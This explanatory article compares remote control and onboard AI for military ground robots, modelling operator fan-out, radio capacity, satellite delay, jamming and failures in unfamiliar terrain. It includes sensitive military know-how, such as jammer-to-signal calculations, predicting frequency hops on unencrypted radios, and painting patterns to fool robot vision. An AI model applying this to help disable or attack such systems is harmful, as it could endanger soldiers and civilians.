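# Remote control or onboard AI for military robots, and why new environments bring unforeseen failures

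## Control from a distance and decisions on board

A military robot is a powered machine with no crew aboard that carries loads, keeps watch, clears mines or fights for an armed force. Today a soldier usually steers it from a distance with a screen and a hand controller, but a computer program can also steer it, running either on the robot or on a computer elsewhere. Armed forces increasingly want the program on board because communication links fail in war and operators are scarce. The standard objection is that an autonomous machine in unfamiliar conditions goes wrong in ways its makers did not foresee, and becomes reliable only after many failures and corrections.

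Remote control is the older method. The Soviet army sent radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and German troops later steered small demolition vehicles by cable. In the 2000s, American crews at bases in Nevada flew Predator aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan by satellite link.

War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* reports that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, mainly hauling supplies and bringing back the wounded. Most such vehicles still depend on a remote operator, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and any autonomy they have tends to cover single tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

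### Where the decision happens and who makes it

In September 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched an initiative called Army of Robots. Its website calls for "full autonomy", while the voiceover of its launch video describes people controlling the machines from a safe distance, as NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026) reported. Both can be true, but only because talk of autonomy combines two separate questions: where the computing that turns sensor readings into movement happens, and whether a person or a program makes the decisions.

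Teleoperation means steering a robot from a distance, moment by moment, over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands out and video or data back. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US standards institute, reserves the term for operators who work from the robot's sensor feedback and uses "remote control" only for those who watch the robot directly. Everyday usage ignores this distinction, but it affects what the link must carry, because an operator who steers by camera needs continuous video. An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise stronger than the signal, so that the receiver cannot read it.

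Onboard autonomy means that the robot's own computer senses, decides and acts without outside instructions. Off-board AI is a program on a distant computer that steers the robot over a link, in place of a human operator. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | Decision made away from the vehicle | Decision made on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | Teleoperation: needs a working link and an operator's time | A crewed vehicle: needs no control link, but puts a person in danger |
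| **A program decides** | Off-board AI: needs a working link, but no operator at the controls | Onboard autonomy: needs neither while it is working properly |

Running a robot's AI on computers elsewhere can save money. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot-control models, argues that a factory with a hundred robots may pay more for a hundred onboard processors than for a smaller shared pool in a data centre, because onboard processors sit idle much of the time. RAND sees the same choice on the battlefield. Giving each robot enough computing power to drive across a war zone makes it much more expensive and complex, but moving the computing elsewhere makes the robot depend on a vulnerable communications link again.

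Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, show how a weak connection can interrupt a robot that depends on a remote model. In their simulated building, a large model in the cloud picks the robot's next waypoint, and a small controller on board drives there. The robot keeps moving only if the next waypoint arrives before it has used up the current one, so it has to allow time for uploading its camera images, running the model and downloading the answer, plus a margin for delay. If the signal is weak when the robot sends the request or when the answer is due, it runs out of instructions. They steered the robot towards good reception before it sent the request, which gave the highest task success of the methods they compared. But this method relies on a map of signal strength, which an enemy can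 make inaccurate by jamming the signal during a mission.

Off-board AI removes the shortage of operators but still depends on a link. It also adds a server that many robots share, which *PhyAI* describes as a larger failure domain. The military worry is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many robots together because they share software, parts or a link. Onboard autonomy can fail this way too, since every robot in a fleet may run the same faulty program. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025) recommends that robots in critical work be able to switch to a backup server or to their own computer when the network fails. The second option requires some onboard autonomy.

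### From a joystick to an order

Real machines mix these cases. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, describes four modes of operation as points on a continuum. A tracked robot might have to take water and batteries to a position five kilometres away, with a fresh shell crater across the route three kilometres in. At 15 kilometres an hour, which War on the Rocks gives as the upper end of typical speeds, the trip would take at least twenty minutes.

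In direct teleoperation, the operator controls the throttle and steering for all twenty kilometres, watching through the robot's camera. Software may mark a crater on the screen, but it doesn't steer or change speed. If the video freezes at kilometre three, what happens next depends on the robot's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when its control link drops. It might stop, or back up along its own track to where the signal was good. Stopping can be unsafe. War on the Rocks describes vehicles stranded in craters or on exposed roads after their video links broke.

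In safeguarded teleoperation, the operator drives the robot, but the robot checks each command against its own sensor data and blocks any that would endanger it, such as one that would tip it into a crater. The operator then has to find a way around the hazard.

With shared control, the operator indicates a direction and the robot chooses its own path past the crater. Their assessments of the same ground can conflict. Feng and colleagues mention software that measures only the shape of the terrain and classifies bushes as solid obstacles. On the supply run, a robot with such software might brake in the open in front of a shrub that its operator would have driven over.

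Supervised autonomy goes further, with the robot acting by itself while a person sets its goals and can step in. The operator marks the destination and the areas to avoid, then turns to something else until the robot reports that it is stuck. The link carries occasional position reports instead of continuous video. Researchers describe the saving in labour in terms of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once. Fan-out depends largely on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without an operator's attention, and interaction time, which is how long an operator needs to get it working acceptably again. All of this assumes that the robot detects when it is in trouble, but it may drive into a flooded crater without recognising the hazard and so fail to alert the operator.

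A fully autonomous robot gets its order at the depot and needs no link after that. NIST defines full autonomy as accomplishing a mission "within a defined scope", without human intervention, while adapting to conditions. The scope matters because the same supply robot, with the same software, could be fully autonomous on a farm track and useless in a shelled wood. NIST characterises a machine's autonomous capability by the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people.

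Newman (2021), in *Coming to Terms*, objects to the idea of levels, arguing that an actor either performs a task autonomously or has supervision, with nothing in between. That seems right for a single task. But the supply run consists of many tasks (holding speed, avoiding holes, choosing the route, deciding whether to go at all), and a robot can do some of them alone and others under supervision. A "level" roughly describes which tasks the robot does alone.

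### When the robot is armed

Choosing a target is another such task, and it can be automated separately from driving. A robot that drives itself may carry only water, while a remotely driven one could carry a gun that picks its own targets. According to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which asks whether the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a weapon through the last stretch to a target, usually doesn't meet that definition because a person has usually chosen the target, as with the target lock on some Ukrainian drones.

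For weapons, lost-link behaviour is a matter of policy as well as engineering. In the 2012 text of the directive, the US Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets for themselves when communications fail. However, no general American rule requires a person to approve each shot, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth. A revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people treat terms for quite different arrangements as interchangeable.

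### The argument in premises

The case for onboard AI and the warning about it fit into one chain.

1. A robot without a crew must be steered over a link or from on board.
2. In war, links and operators both run short.
3. Large fleets therefore need onboard AI.
4. A novel environment (conditions that differ from those in which a system was designed, trained and tested) brings failure modes, or distinct ways of going wrong, that nobody foresaw.
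5. People discover these failure modes mostly by operating the machines.
6. Early deployments therefore fail, and engineers correct them step by step.

A robot can be steered both over a link and from on board. For example, an operator may drive it for four kilometres before it covers the fifth alone, behind a hill with no signal. The claim that steering comes from one source or the other is close to true by definition, so hardly any observation could refute it, but engineering descriptions of real robots can show how misleading it is to treat the two as mutually exclusive.

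Whether links are in short supply can be checked against records of lost signals, jamming and control range, and whether operators are can be checked against counts of crews per robot. War on the Rocks gives some support on range, reporting that designers built many early Ukrainian ground robots to be controlled from two to five kilometres away, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres. Difficult ground makes remote control harder. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, in 2018 that the amount of information an operator needs to drive through tunnels or rubble at any reasonable speed is "huge". However, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes ground robots as harder to jam than aerial drones. An enemy cannot jam a fibre-optic cable, although RAND notes that the cable limits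 the robot's range and that blast or rough terrain can cut it. RAND also takes the view that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the personnel an army needs. They do keep the operator alive when the robot is destroyed.

Whether large fleets need onboard AI depends on how severe those shortages are and whether other measures, such as more relays and operator schools, could relieve them. Experiments that measure how many robots one person can handle are the most direct test, and a large fleet that manages with teleoperation is evidence against the need for onboard AI. Ukraine's 100,000 missions are evidence against the claim that scale is impossible without autonomy. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that some onboard software, enough to bridge a signal gap or let one operator watch three robots, would make the same fleet cheaper to run and harder to stop. The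 case for "full autonomy" depends on the stronger claim, which needs more evidence.

Showing that a failure mode was unforeseen requires incident reports detailed enough to show what the designers had expected. A crash alone proves little, because somebody may have ignored a hazard the engineers had already listed, in which case the cause was carelessness rather than novelty. The problem may also not be specific to autonomy. Ukrainian ground robots that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, according to War on the Rocks, and a person is steering most of them. Clay can clog a robot's track whether a person or software is driving. A human driver may be better able to improvise afterward, but only a comparison of the two kinds of control under the same conditions could show how much that helps.

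The claim that operation reveals the failures would be weaker if simulation and structured trials caught most of them first. The useful figure is the share of serious faults found only after deployment. There is reason to expect this share to be substantial, because a simulator cannot reveal a fault caused by something its builders left out. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that engineers can tune a simulator's settings against real measurements, but no setting makes up for a missing mechanism, such as a cable that twists. Real trials on rough ground might reveal such faults before the robots are used in war.

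Step-by-step correction should show up as reliability growth, a fall in the failure rate as people find and fix faults during use. C4ISRNET describes the best-known example. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Californian desert, and a converted Humvee failed 7.5 miles into a course of roughly 150. Eighteen months later, several teams completed a 132-mile circuit. The vehicles improved quickly through trial and error, but the desert was empty and nobody was trying to stop them. An enemy who changes frequencies, digs new obstacles or learns to fool a camera keeps making the environment unfamiliar, so a falling failure rate can rise again. Long runs of wartime data on the same type of robot would show whether corrections outpace these changes.

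## Models of how many robots operators and radio links can support

### The fan-out equation

A robot that needs occasional help alternates between neglect time (NT), when it works alone, and interaction time (IT), when an operator attends to it. The whole cycle lasts NT + IT, so the robot uses up IT / (NT + IT) of one person's attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, named this share "robot attention demand". Fan-out is its inverse, because a person who gives each robot a tenth of their time can look after ten:

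FO = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a supply robot runs for nine minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can support, is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10, so a fleet of 1,000 robots needs 100 operators. If the fleet moves to unfamiliar ground, where each robot needs help after two minutes, fan-out falls to (2 + 1) / 1 = 3 and the fleet needs 334 operators. That may be optimistic, since unfamiliar problems probably also take longer to solve. If each problem took two minutes to solve, fan-out would be (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 and the fleet would need 500 operators.

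The labour that autonomy saves depends on the terrain as well as the software. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot that drives along a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is shorter in a denser wood but doesn't depend on the wood's size. Driving more slowly lengthens neglect time without making the robot more capable, so a long neglect time means little unless one also knows the robot's speed.

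With teleoperation, neglect time (how long a robot can be left unattended) is close to zero, and fan-out (how many robots one operator can control at once) is close to one. A fleet can still have fewer operators than vehicles if each vehicle is parked for part of the day. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) reports a 40% labour saving with 0.6 operators per vehicle, but losses rose steeply below that ratio. If military supply robots stood idle at depots as often as those freight vehicles, 1,000 of them would need about 600 operators.

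Estimates of how many robots one operator can support can be very high when the robots mostly run themselves. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning tasks with objects such as a brush and a test tube, timed how often a single robot needed a person. Based on those timings, ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's day, depending on the task. But these figures are averages, and they don't limit how many robots might need the operator at once.

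### Queues

The equation works only if the robots need the operator one at a time. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a textbook chapter on factories, covers machines that break down at random and share one repairer. For ten supply robots, with an average of nine minutes between stops and one minute per repair, its formula gives about 7.5 robots working at any moment, compared with nine if none had to wait for the operator. A stopped robot waits about two minutes before the operator gets to it, even though the operator is idle 17% of the time, because idle time can't be saved for when several robots are stopped at once.

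Far fewer robots keep working on unfamiliar ground. An army can't triple its operators quickly, so suppose it still has one for every ten robots when neglect time drops to two minutes. The operator fixes one robot a minute without a break, and each robot works for two minutes after a fix, so on average two of the ten are working. A fleet of 1,000 robots with 100 operators would go from about 750 working robots to 200.

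All this still assumes that robots fail independently. A jammer or a snowfall can stop all ten at once, and then the last one waits nine minutes for help. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows how far simultaneous demand can exceed average demand. If every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of remote help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working shifts could cover the whole country. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any moment, and an event that stopped them all would leave nearly eight cars for every operator in the country.

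Pooling operators helps when machines stop at random times. In the textbook's example, ten repairers who each look after six machines keep an average of 35.3 of the sixty running, while the same ten sharing all sixty keep 39.7 running. For robots, pooling requires a network that lets any operator reach any machine, and the operator who answers may know nothing about the robot's situation. Pooling helps little if the whole fleet stops at once.

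Another way to shorten the wait is to ask for help early. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) model a scheme in which a driverless car reports an uncertain situation to a support centre before reaching it. Software there simulates what might happen next, and a different operator gives an instruction for each possible scene, so the car has an answer ready when it arrives. Each request therefore creates tasks for many operators at once, but remote support was still much more efficient in the model than putting a safety driver in every car.

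Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, disagrees that fan-out is an upper bound. She finds that when neglect and interaction times vary, the largest team one person can manage is always at least as big as the equation gives. The disagreement is probably about what counts as managing. In the queue above, adding an eleventh robot raises the average number at work from 7.5 to 7.9 because it fills some of the operator's idle time. The team gets more done, though each robot waits longer. That could be acceptable for robots surveying a field, but not for a robot stuck on an exposed road with a wounded soldier aboard. In the second case, the equation is better treated as an upper bound.

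### Measuring the times

Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. These times were too high because real users redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, or didn't trust them and gave them only short errands. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot either stops making progress or gets another command. Their equation is FO = AT / IT. If the robot keeps working throughout the interaction, activity time equals NT + IT and the two equations agree. If it stands still during the interaction, the new equation gives a fan-out one robot lower.

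They tested this with groups of eight people racing for prize money, each with 18 simulated robots and ten targets to find. "Simple" robots stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to get around it, and "plan" robots computed a path around all the obstacles within sensor range.

| Robot type | Fan-out with 22% obstacles | Fan-out with 35% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.84 | 1.46 |
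| Bounce | 3.36 | 2.94 |
| Plan | 9.09 | 5.11 |

The smartest robots had the highest fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) in both the easy and hard mazes, but their fan-out also fell the most in the hard maze, by 44% compared with 21% for the simple robots. An army that based its number of operators on the easy maze would have had far too few for the hard one. These robots never crashed or fell into holes, so users would probably trust real machines less and interrupt them more often.

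Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, wanted to estimate fan-out from trials with individual robots, without testing every team size. They made 40 students neglect a robot for a set time by giving them arithmetic problems and a second robot to look after, and recorded how the first robot's performance declined. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity, while robots driven by joystick or told only what to do at the next junction were at or near zero.

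The recordings also showed that when an operator came back to a robot, its performance didn't improve until the operator had worked out where it was and what it was doing. Leaving that time out of IT makes fan-out look higher than it is.

Crandall and colleagues repeated part of the study with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight users played Tetris as the distraction. The waypoint method still tolerated neglect better than junction-by-junction instructions, but it lost the overall advantage it had in simulation. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so waypoints users placed on the map didn't always end up in the right spot.

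### Waiting and trust

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT) to the equation:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. An experiment measured both kinds of waiting with twelve people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. On average, operators took 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem, vehicles queued for 35 seconds, and problems went unnoticed for 263.7 seconds. Participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

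Including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The 67% cut was for software that suggested ways to smooth out upcoming busy periods. People using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Applied to the supply fleet, they would reduce the number of robots per operator from ten to between three and six, and raise the number of operators from 100 to between roughly 155 and 300.

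The correction may go too far. The two-minute wait in the queue of ten robots reduces the fan-out of the supply robots to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. But a team of four wouldn't queue for two minutes, because waiting time depends on team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found this kind of error when they compared four prediction methods with an actual result. Twelve people had eight minutes to fetch objects from a simulated maze with two, four, six or eight robots, and lost any robot still inside at the end. The number of objects fetched levelled off at six robots. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams, which put the best size between four and six.

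None of the four methods predicted that consistently. The version with waiting times gave steady estimates that were too low. The original equation gave higher estimates when its data came from trials with more robots. This is because neglect time depends partly on the operator, and people with only two robots attended to them more than necessary, which shortened their neglect time.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built that into the model by splitting neglect time into the time a robot can run by itself and the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as the two times diverge. If a robot can run for nine minutes but its operator checks it every four, fan-out is about five instead of a possible ten. If the operator expects it to run for fifteen minutes, it sits idle for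 six.

In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, as the new model predicted. Their abstract gives no figure for the overestimate, so the 36–67% from Cummings and Mitchell remains the best indication of how large such errors can be, though it measures a different correction. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new model was again more accurate in a second test setting, where the environment and the robots' behaviour were more uncertain. The model is especially useful on unfamiliar ground, where operators have had no chance to learn how long they can leave a robot alone.

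Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the basic equation ignores false alarms. If each supply robot raised one false alarm for every real one, and dismissing it took a minute, fan-out would drop from ten to five. The equation also applies only to robots with separate jobs. When an operator has to coordinate robots, as in a convoy, the operator's work grows faster than the number of robots, according to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*.

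Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in three experiments that commanding robots in groups instead of one at a time allows larger teams, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, report that teams in practice range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. They also question whether to maximise fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control. In their experiment, people working in pairs controlled over a third fewer robots each than people working alone. On the harder of two tasks, though, the pairs felt less pressed for time and answered 42% more of a commander's questions, so they had more of the spare attention an operator needs when several robots fail together.

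### How much video a channel can carry

The load on a radio link is the number of robots times the data rate of each, and most of that data is video. Romaniak and Levus assume 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for an ordinary video feed in their simulations of supply robots (*Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*). A thousand such feeds would need 8,000 Mbit/s.

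A channel can carry at most C = B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is its width in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a channel is 20 megahertz wide and the signal is 31 times as powerful as the noise, the limit is 20 × 5 = 100 Mbit/s, or twelve video feeds, and real radios carry less. Units far enough apart can use the same frequencies, so 1,000 robots spread along a front don't all have to share the same capacity, but thirty in one valley do.

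Supervised autonomy reduces the load on radio links as well as the shortage of operators. If 100 operators supervise 1,000 robots and each looks at one robot at a time, they need 100 video feeds. The other 900 robots can each send a 100-byte position report every second, which adds up to less than 1 Mbit/s. The saving shrinks when many robots need attention at once, because the extra operators brought in to help would all want video too.

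### Delay

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. A radio signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down. Steering needs two such trips, one for the picture and one for the command, so the robot responds at least 0.48 seconds after something appears in front of it. At 15 kilometres an hour, the robot covers two metres in that time. Satellites in low orbit, at around 550 kilometres, cut the travel time to less than a hundredth of a second when they are overhead. Processing and ground networks typically bring the total to some tens of milliseconds, or about 20 centimetres of driving.

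Two metres is awkward but manageable on an open track. Near a crater it becomes a problem, because the operator corrects the steering, sees no effect, corrects again and overshoots. Encoding the video and sending it through busy networks can add far more delay than the satellite does. Romaniak and Levus write that delays in remote control over networks often exceed one to ten seconds. With a two-second delay, the operator must keep to 1.8 kilometres an hour if the robot is to move no more than a metre before it can respond. A five-kilometre supply run then occupies the operator for nearly three hours instead of twenty minutes.

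### Jamming and distance

Engineers gauge jamming by the jammer-to-signal ratio, or J/S: the strength of the jammer's signal at the receiver divided by that of the wanted signal. In open space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas on both sides

J/S = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter / distance to jammer)²

In one example, an operator has a one-watt transmitter, and a robot drives from the operator straight towards a ten-watt jammer 15 kilometres away. After two kilometres, the jammer-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the robot is 10 × (2/13)² = 0.24, so the operator's signal is about four times as strong as the jammer's. The two signals are equally strong at 3.6 kilometres. At ten kilometres, with the jammer five kilometres ahead, J/S is 10 × (10/5)² = 40. With the same equipment, a jammer may therefore have no effect on a short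 mission but make a longer one impossible.

Close to the ground, signals often fade more steeply, roughly with the fourth power of distance, which favours the nearer transmitter. In the same example, the point of equality moves out to 5.4 kilometres, but J/S at ten kilometres rises to 160. A drone high in the air lacks this protection because it has a clear path to distant jammers, which helps to explain why ground robots can be harder to jam.

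Video travels from the robot to the operator, so it depends on the jammer's strength at the operator's receiver. With the robot ten kilometres out, J/S at the operator is 10 × (10/15)² = 4.4, much lower than the 40 at the robot. The video is still likely to fail before the commands because it carries so much more data. By the capacity formula, if the jammer's power counts as noise, a 20-megahertz channel can carry 8 Mbit/s only while J/S stays below about 3, 0.4 Mbit/s up to about 70, and commands at 0.01 Mbit/s up to nearly 3,000. Ordinary radios don't come close to these theoretical limits, but the order of failure is realistic, and a robot may still be receiving commands after its operator has lost the picture.

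### Protecting the link

Armed forces can do a lot about these problems before they need full autonomy. The table shows the effect of the main remedies for the robot at ten kilometres, where J/S for commands is 40.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One relay, 6.3 km out | J/S of about 5 on each hop | Another machine to buy, place and lose; more delay and radio traffic |
| Directional antenna with tenfold gain | J/S of 4 | Has to stay pointed at a moving robot |
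| Hopping across 100 frequencies | J/S of 0.4 if the jammer has to cover them all | Needs much more spectrum; fails if the enemy can predict the hops |
| Low-orbit satellites | Replaces the ground radio path; antenna points up, away from ground jammers | Needs a terminal and open sky; one outage can cut off a whole fleet |
| Fibre-optic cable | No radio signal to jam | Limits range and movement; the cable can break |
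| Sending less data | Video tolerates about 23 times as much jamming | Software decides what the operator sees |

A relay gives limited help because the enemy can jam its receiver too. A relay eight kilometres out, close behind the robot, would face a J/S of 13 on the signal from the operator. The best position is a compromise, and it changes whenever the robot or the jammer moves. Directional antennas work well for commands, since the operator is behind the robot and the jammer is in front. To receive video, however, the operator's antenna has to point at the robot, and in this example the jammer lies in exactly the same direction, so the antenna strengthens both signals.

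Frequency hopping is cheap, but its benefit depends on keeping the hopping sequence secret. Romaniak and Levus note that several hobby radio systems used on drones have no built-in encryption, so an enemy who picks up the signal can predict the next frequency. Encryption keeps the enemy from reading or forging messages, but it doesn't by itself stop a strong enough jamming signal from drowning them out.

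They rate fibre-optic cable as the most reliable protection against electronic warfare at present. Their main objections are that it reduces mobility and keeps operators near the line of contact. Keeping operators that close undercuts one of the reasons for using a remotely controlled robot. A longer cable only partly solves this because the robot has to carry or drag it.

The most striking result in their simulations came from software that sends only the parts of the picture that matter, such as obstacles, instead of full frames. On a poor link, this cut the video load from 8.0 to 0.4 Mbit/s and made a frozen picture usable. In a separate test with interruptions and heavy data loss, storing commands on the robot and falling back on onboard control reduced lost or expired commands from 45% to 8%. On a good link, the system had a slightly longer delay than ordinary video, at 150 milliseconds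 instead of 120. The simulator left out much of how radio behaves in combat, and the picture-selecting software was a simplified prototype. The software could also fail on unfamiliar ground. If it doesn't recognise a flooded crater as an obstacle, the operator may never see it.

None of the radio remedies reduces the number of operators needed. Even with a perfect link, 1,000 teleoperated robots would still need hundreds of operators, so the case for extensive onboard autonomy rests more on fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, than on jamming. Coping with a lost signal alone may require much less autonomy. The design by Romaniak and Levus leaves the operator in full control while the signal is good, shares control as it weakens, and has the robot follow a planned path or stop safely when it disappears. The interruptions they simulated lasted five to ten seconds, in which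 a robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour would travel about 20 to 40 metres.

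## Models of failure in unfamiliar conditions

A robot that drives itself when it loses its control signal will eventually do so on terrain where its makers never tested it. Good test results are evidence of how the robot performs under the test conditions, and how well they predict its performance elsewhere depends on what has changed.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

SAIL-ON, DARPA's research programme on this problem, defines novelty as a situation that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions" in a machine's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a testbed for physical reasoning. Implicit assumptions are harder to deal with because engineers can't plan a test for an assumption they don't know they've made.

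*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated air attack in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two nearby missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays the same. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down. The agent doesn't recognise that anything has changed, so it keeps sending aircraft, and they are shot down too. Assuming the old range explains the first loss, but the later losses happened because the agent never checked whether its plan was still working.

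Many changes do no harm, as Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, found with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a simulated pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Their program predicted the effect of each push from fixed values for gravity, the length of the pole and so on, and never updated them. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length didn't hurt its performance, presumably because the best push was usually still in the same direction. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt, because it changed which push was right. They measure the harm as regret:

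regret = loss from the action taken − loss from the best action

Fresh snow on a flat field changes nearly every pixel in a supply robot's camera image but may not change the best route. A deep hole covered by a thin layer of mud makes the usual route disastrous, though the image barely changes. Boult and colleagues call a change "imperceptible" if it doesn't affect what the sensors pick up, and a machine can't react directly to such a change. Testers who look for unusual-looking ground may therefore test the wrong things.

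An enemy can also change conditions deliberately. In Kosovo in 1999, as Chadwick and colleagues recount, Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced NATO pilots to fly higher than they had expected, which made targets hard to locate. An enemy can therefore surprise human pilots as well as onboard AI. Software is at risk because an enemy can make rare conditions common. For example, a robot's software might mistake a certain pattern of shadows for a wall. If that pattern occurs by chance on one mission in 10,000, testers who run 1,000 missions have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every supply road.

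### Accidents with no broken part

Unforeseen failures can also start inside the machine. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow developed a theory of such failures from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they may be rare. Perrow contrasts a dam, where one failed component brings down others, with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher.

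A supply robot might switch off its rear camera to save power when driving forward, and reverse along its own track when it loses the signal. Each function could pass its own tests, but the robot would still reverse with its rear camera off the first time the signal dropped. A robot with 20 such functions has 190 pairs to test and 1,140 groups of three. One more function, even a safety function, adds 20 pairs. Perrow similarly argues that safeguards add complexity and can create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

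Normal accident theory also applies to remote control, because it was developed to explain accidents in systems run by people, such as Three Mile Island. A teleoperated robot depends on cameras, video encoders, relays, antennas and an operator, which can interact badly. Onboard autonomy removes some of these parts and adds others. It probably also tightens the coupling, because the robot can act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

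Some organisations seem to have avoided the accidents Perrow predicted. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites research on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite their complex, interdependent technology. The researchers credit a culture that defers to expertise, learns from failures and can centralise or delegate authority as the situation requires. Because that culture includes learning from failures, the navy's record is better evidence that disasters are avoidable than that trial and error is unnecessary. Its crews also rehearse the same operations for years, whereas a robot's software may change every few weeks.

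### What a run of clean missions proves

Suppose a robot completes 300 missions without a failure. If its chance of failing on any one mission is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this comes to about 5%. A robot that fails once in a hundred missions would therefore produce 300 clean ones about one time in twenty, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 1%. For n clean trials the general rule is

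upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication and might conclude there was no risk. If 1% of missions failed, a fleet of 1,000 robots each making one mission a day would have ten failures a day.

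Showing that a serious failure is rare takes very long test runs. To show that an armed robot attacks its own side on fewer than one mission in 100,000, an army would need 300,000 missions without such an attack, three times as many missions as Ukraine's ground robots had carried out by August 2026.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take the same fleet about 500 years and 11 billion miles, because the test would have to run until enough deaths had occurred to tell the two rates apart. The driverless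 car company Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, but only after putting its cars into service.

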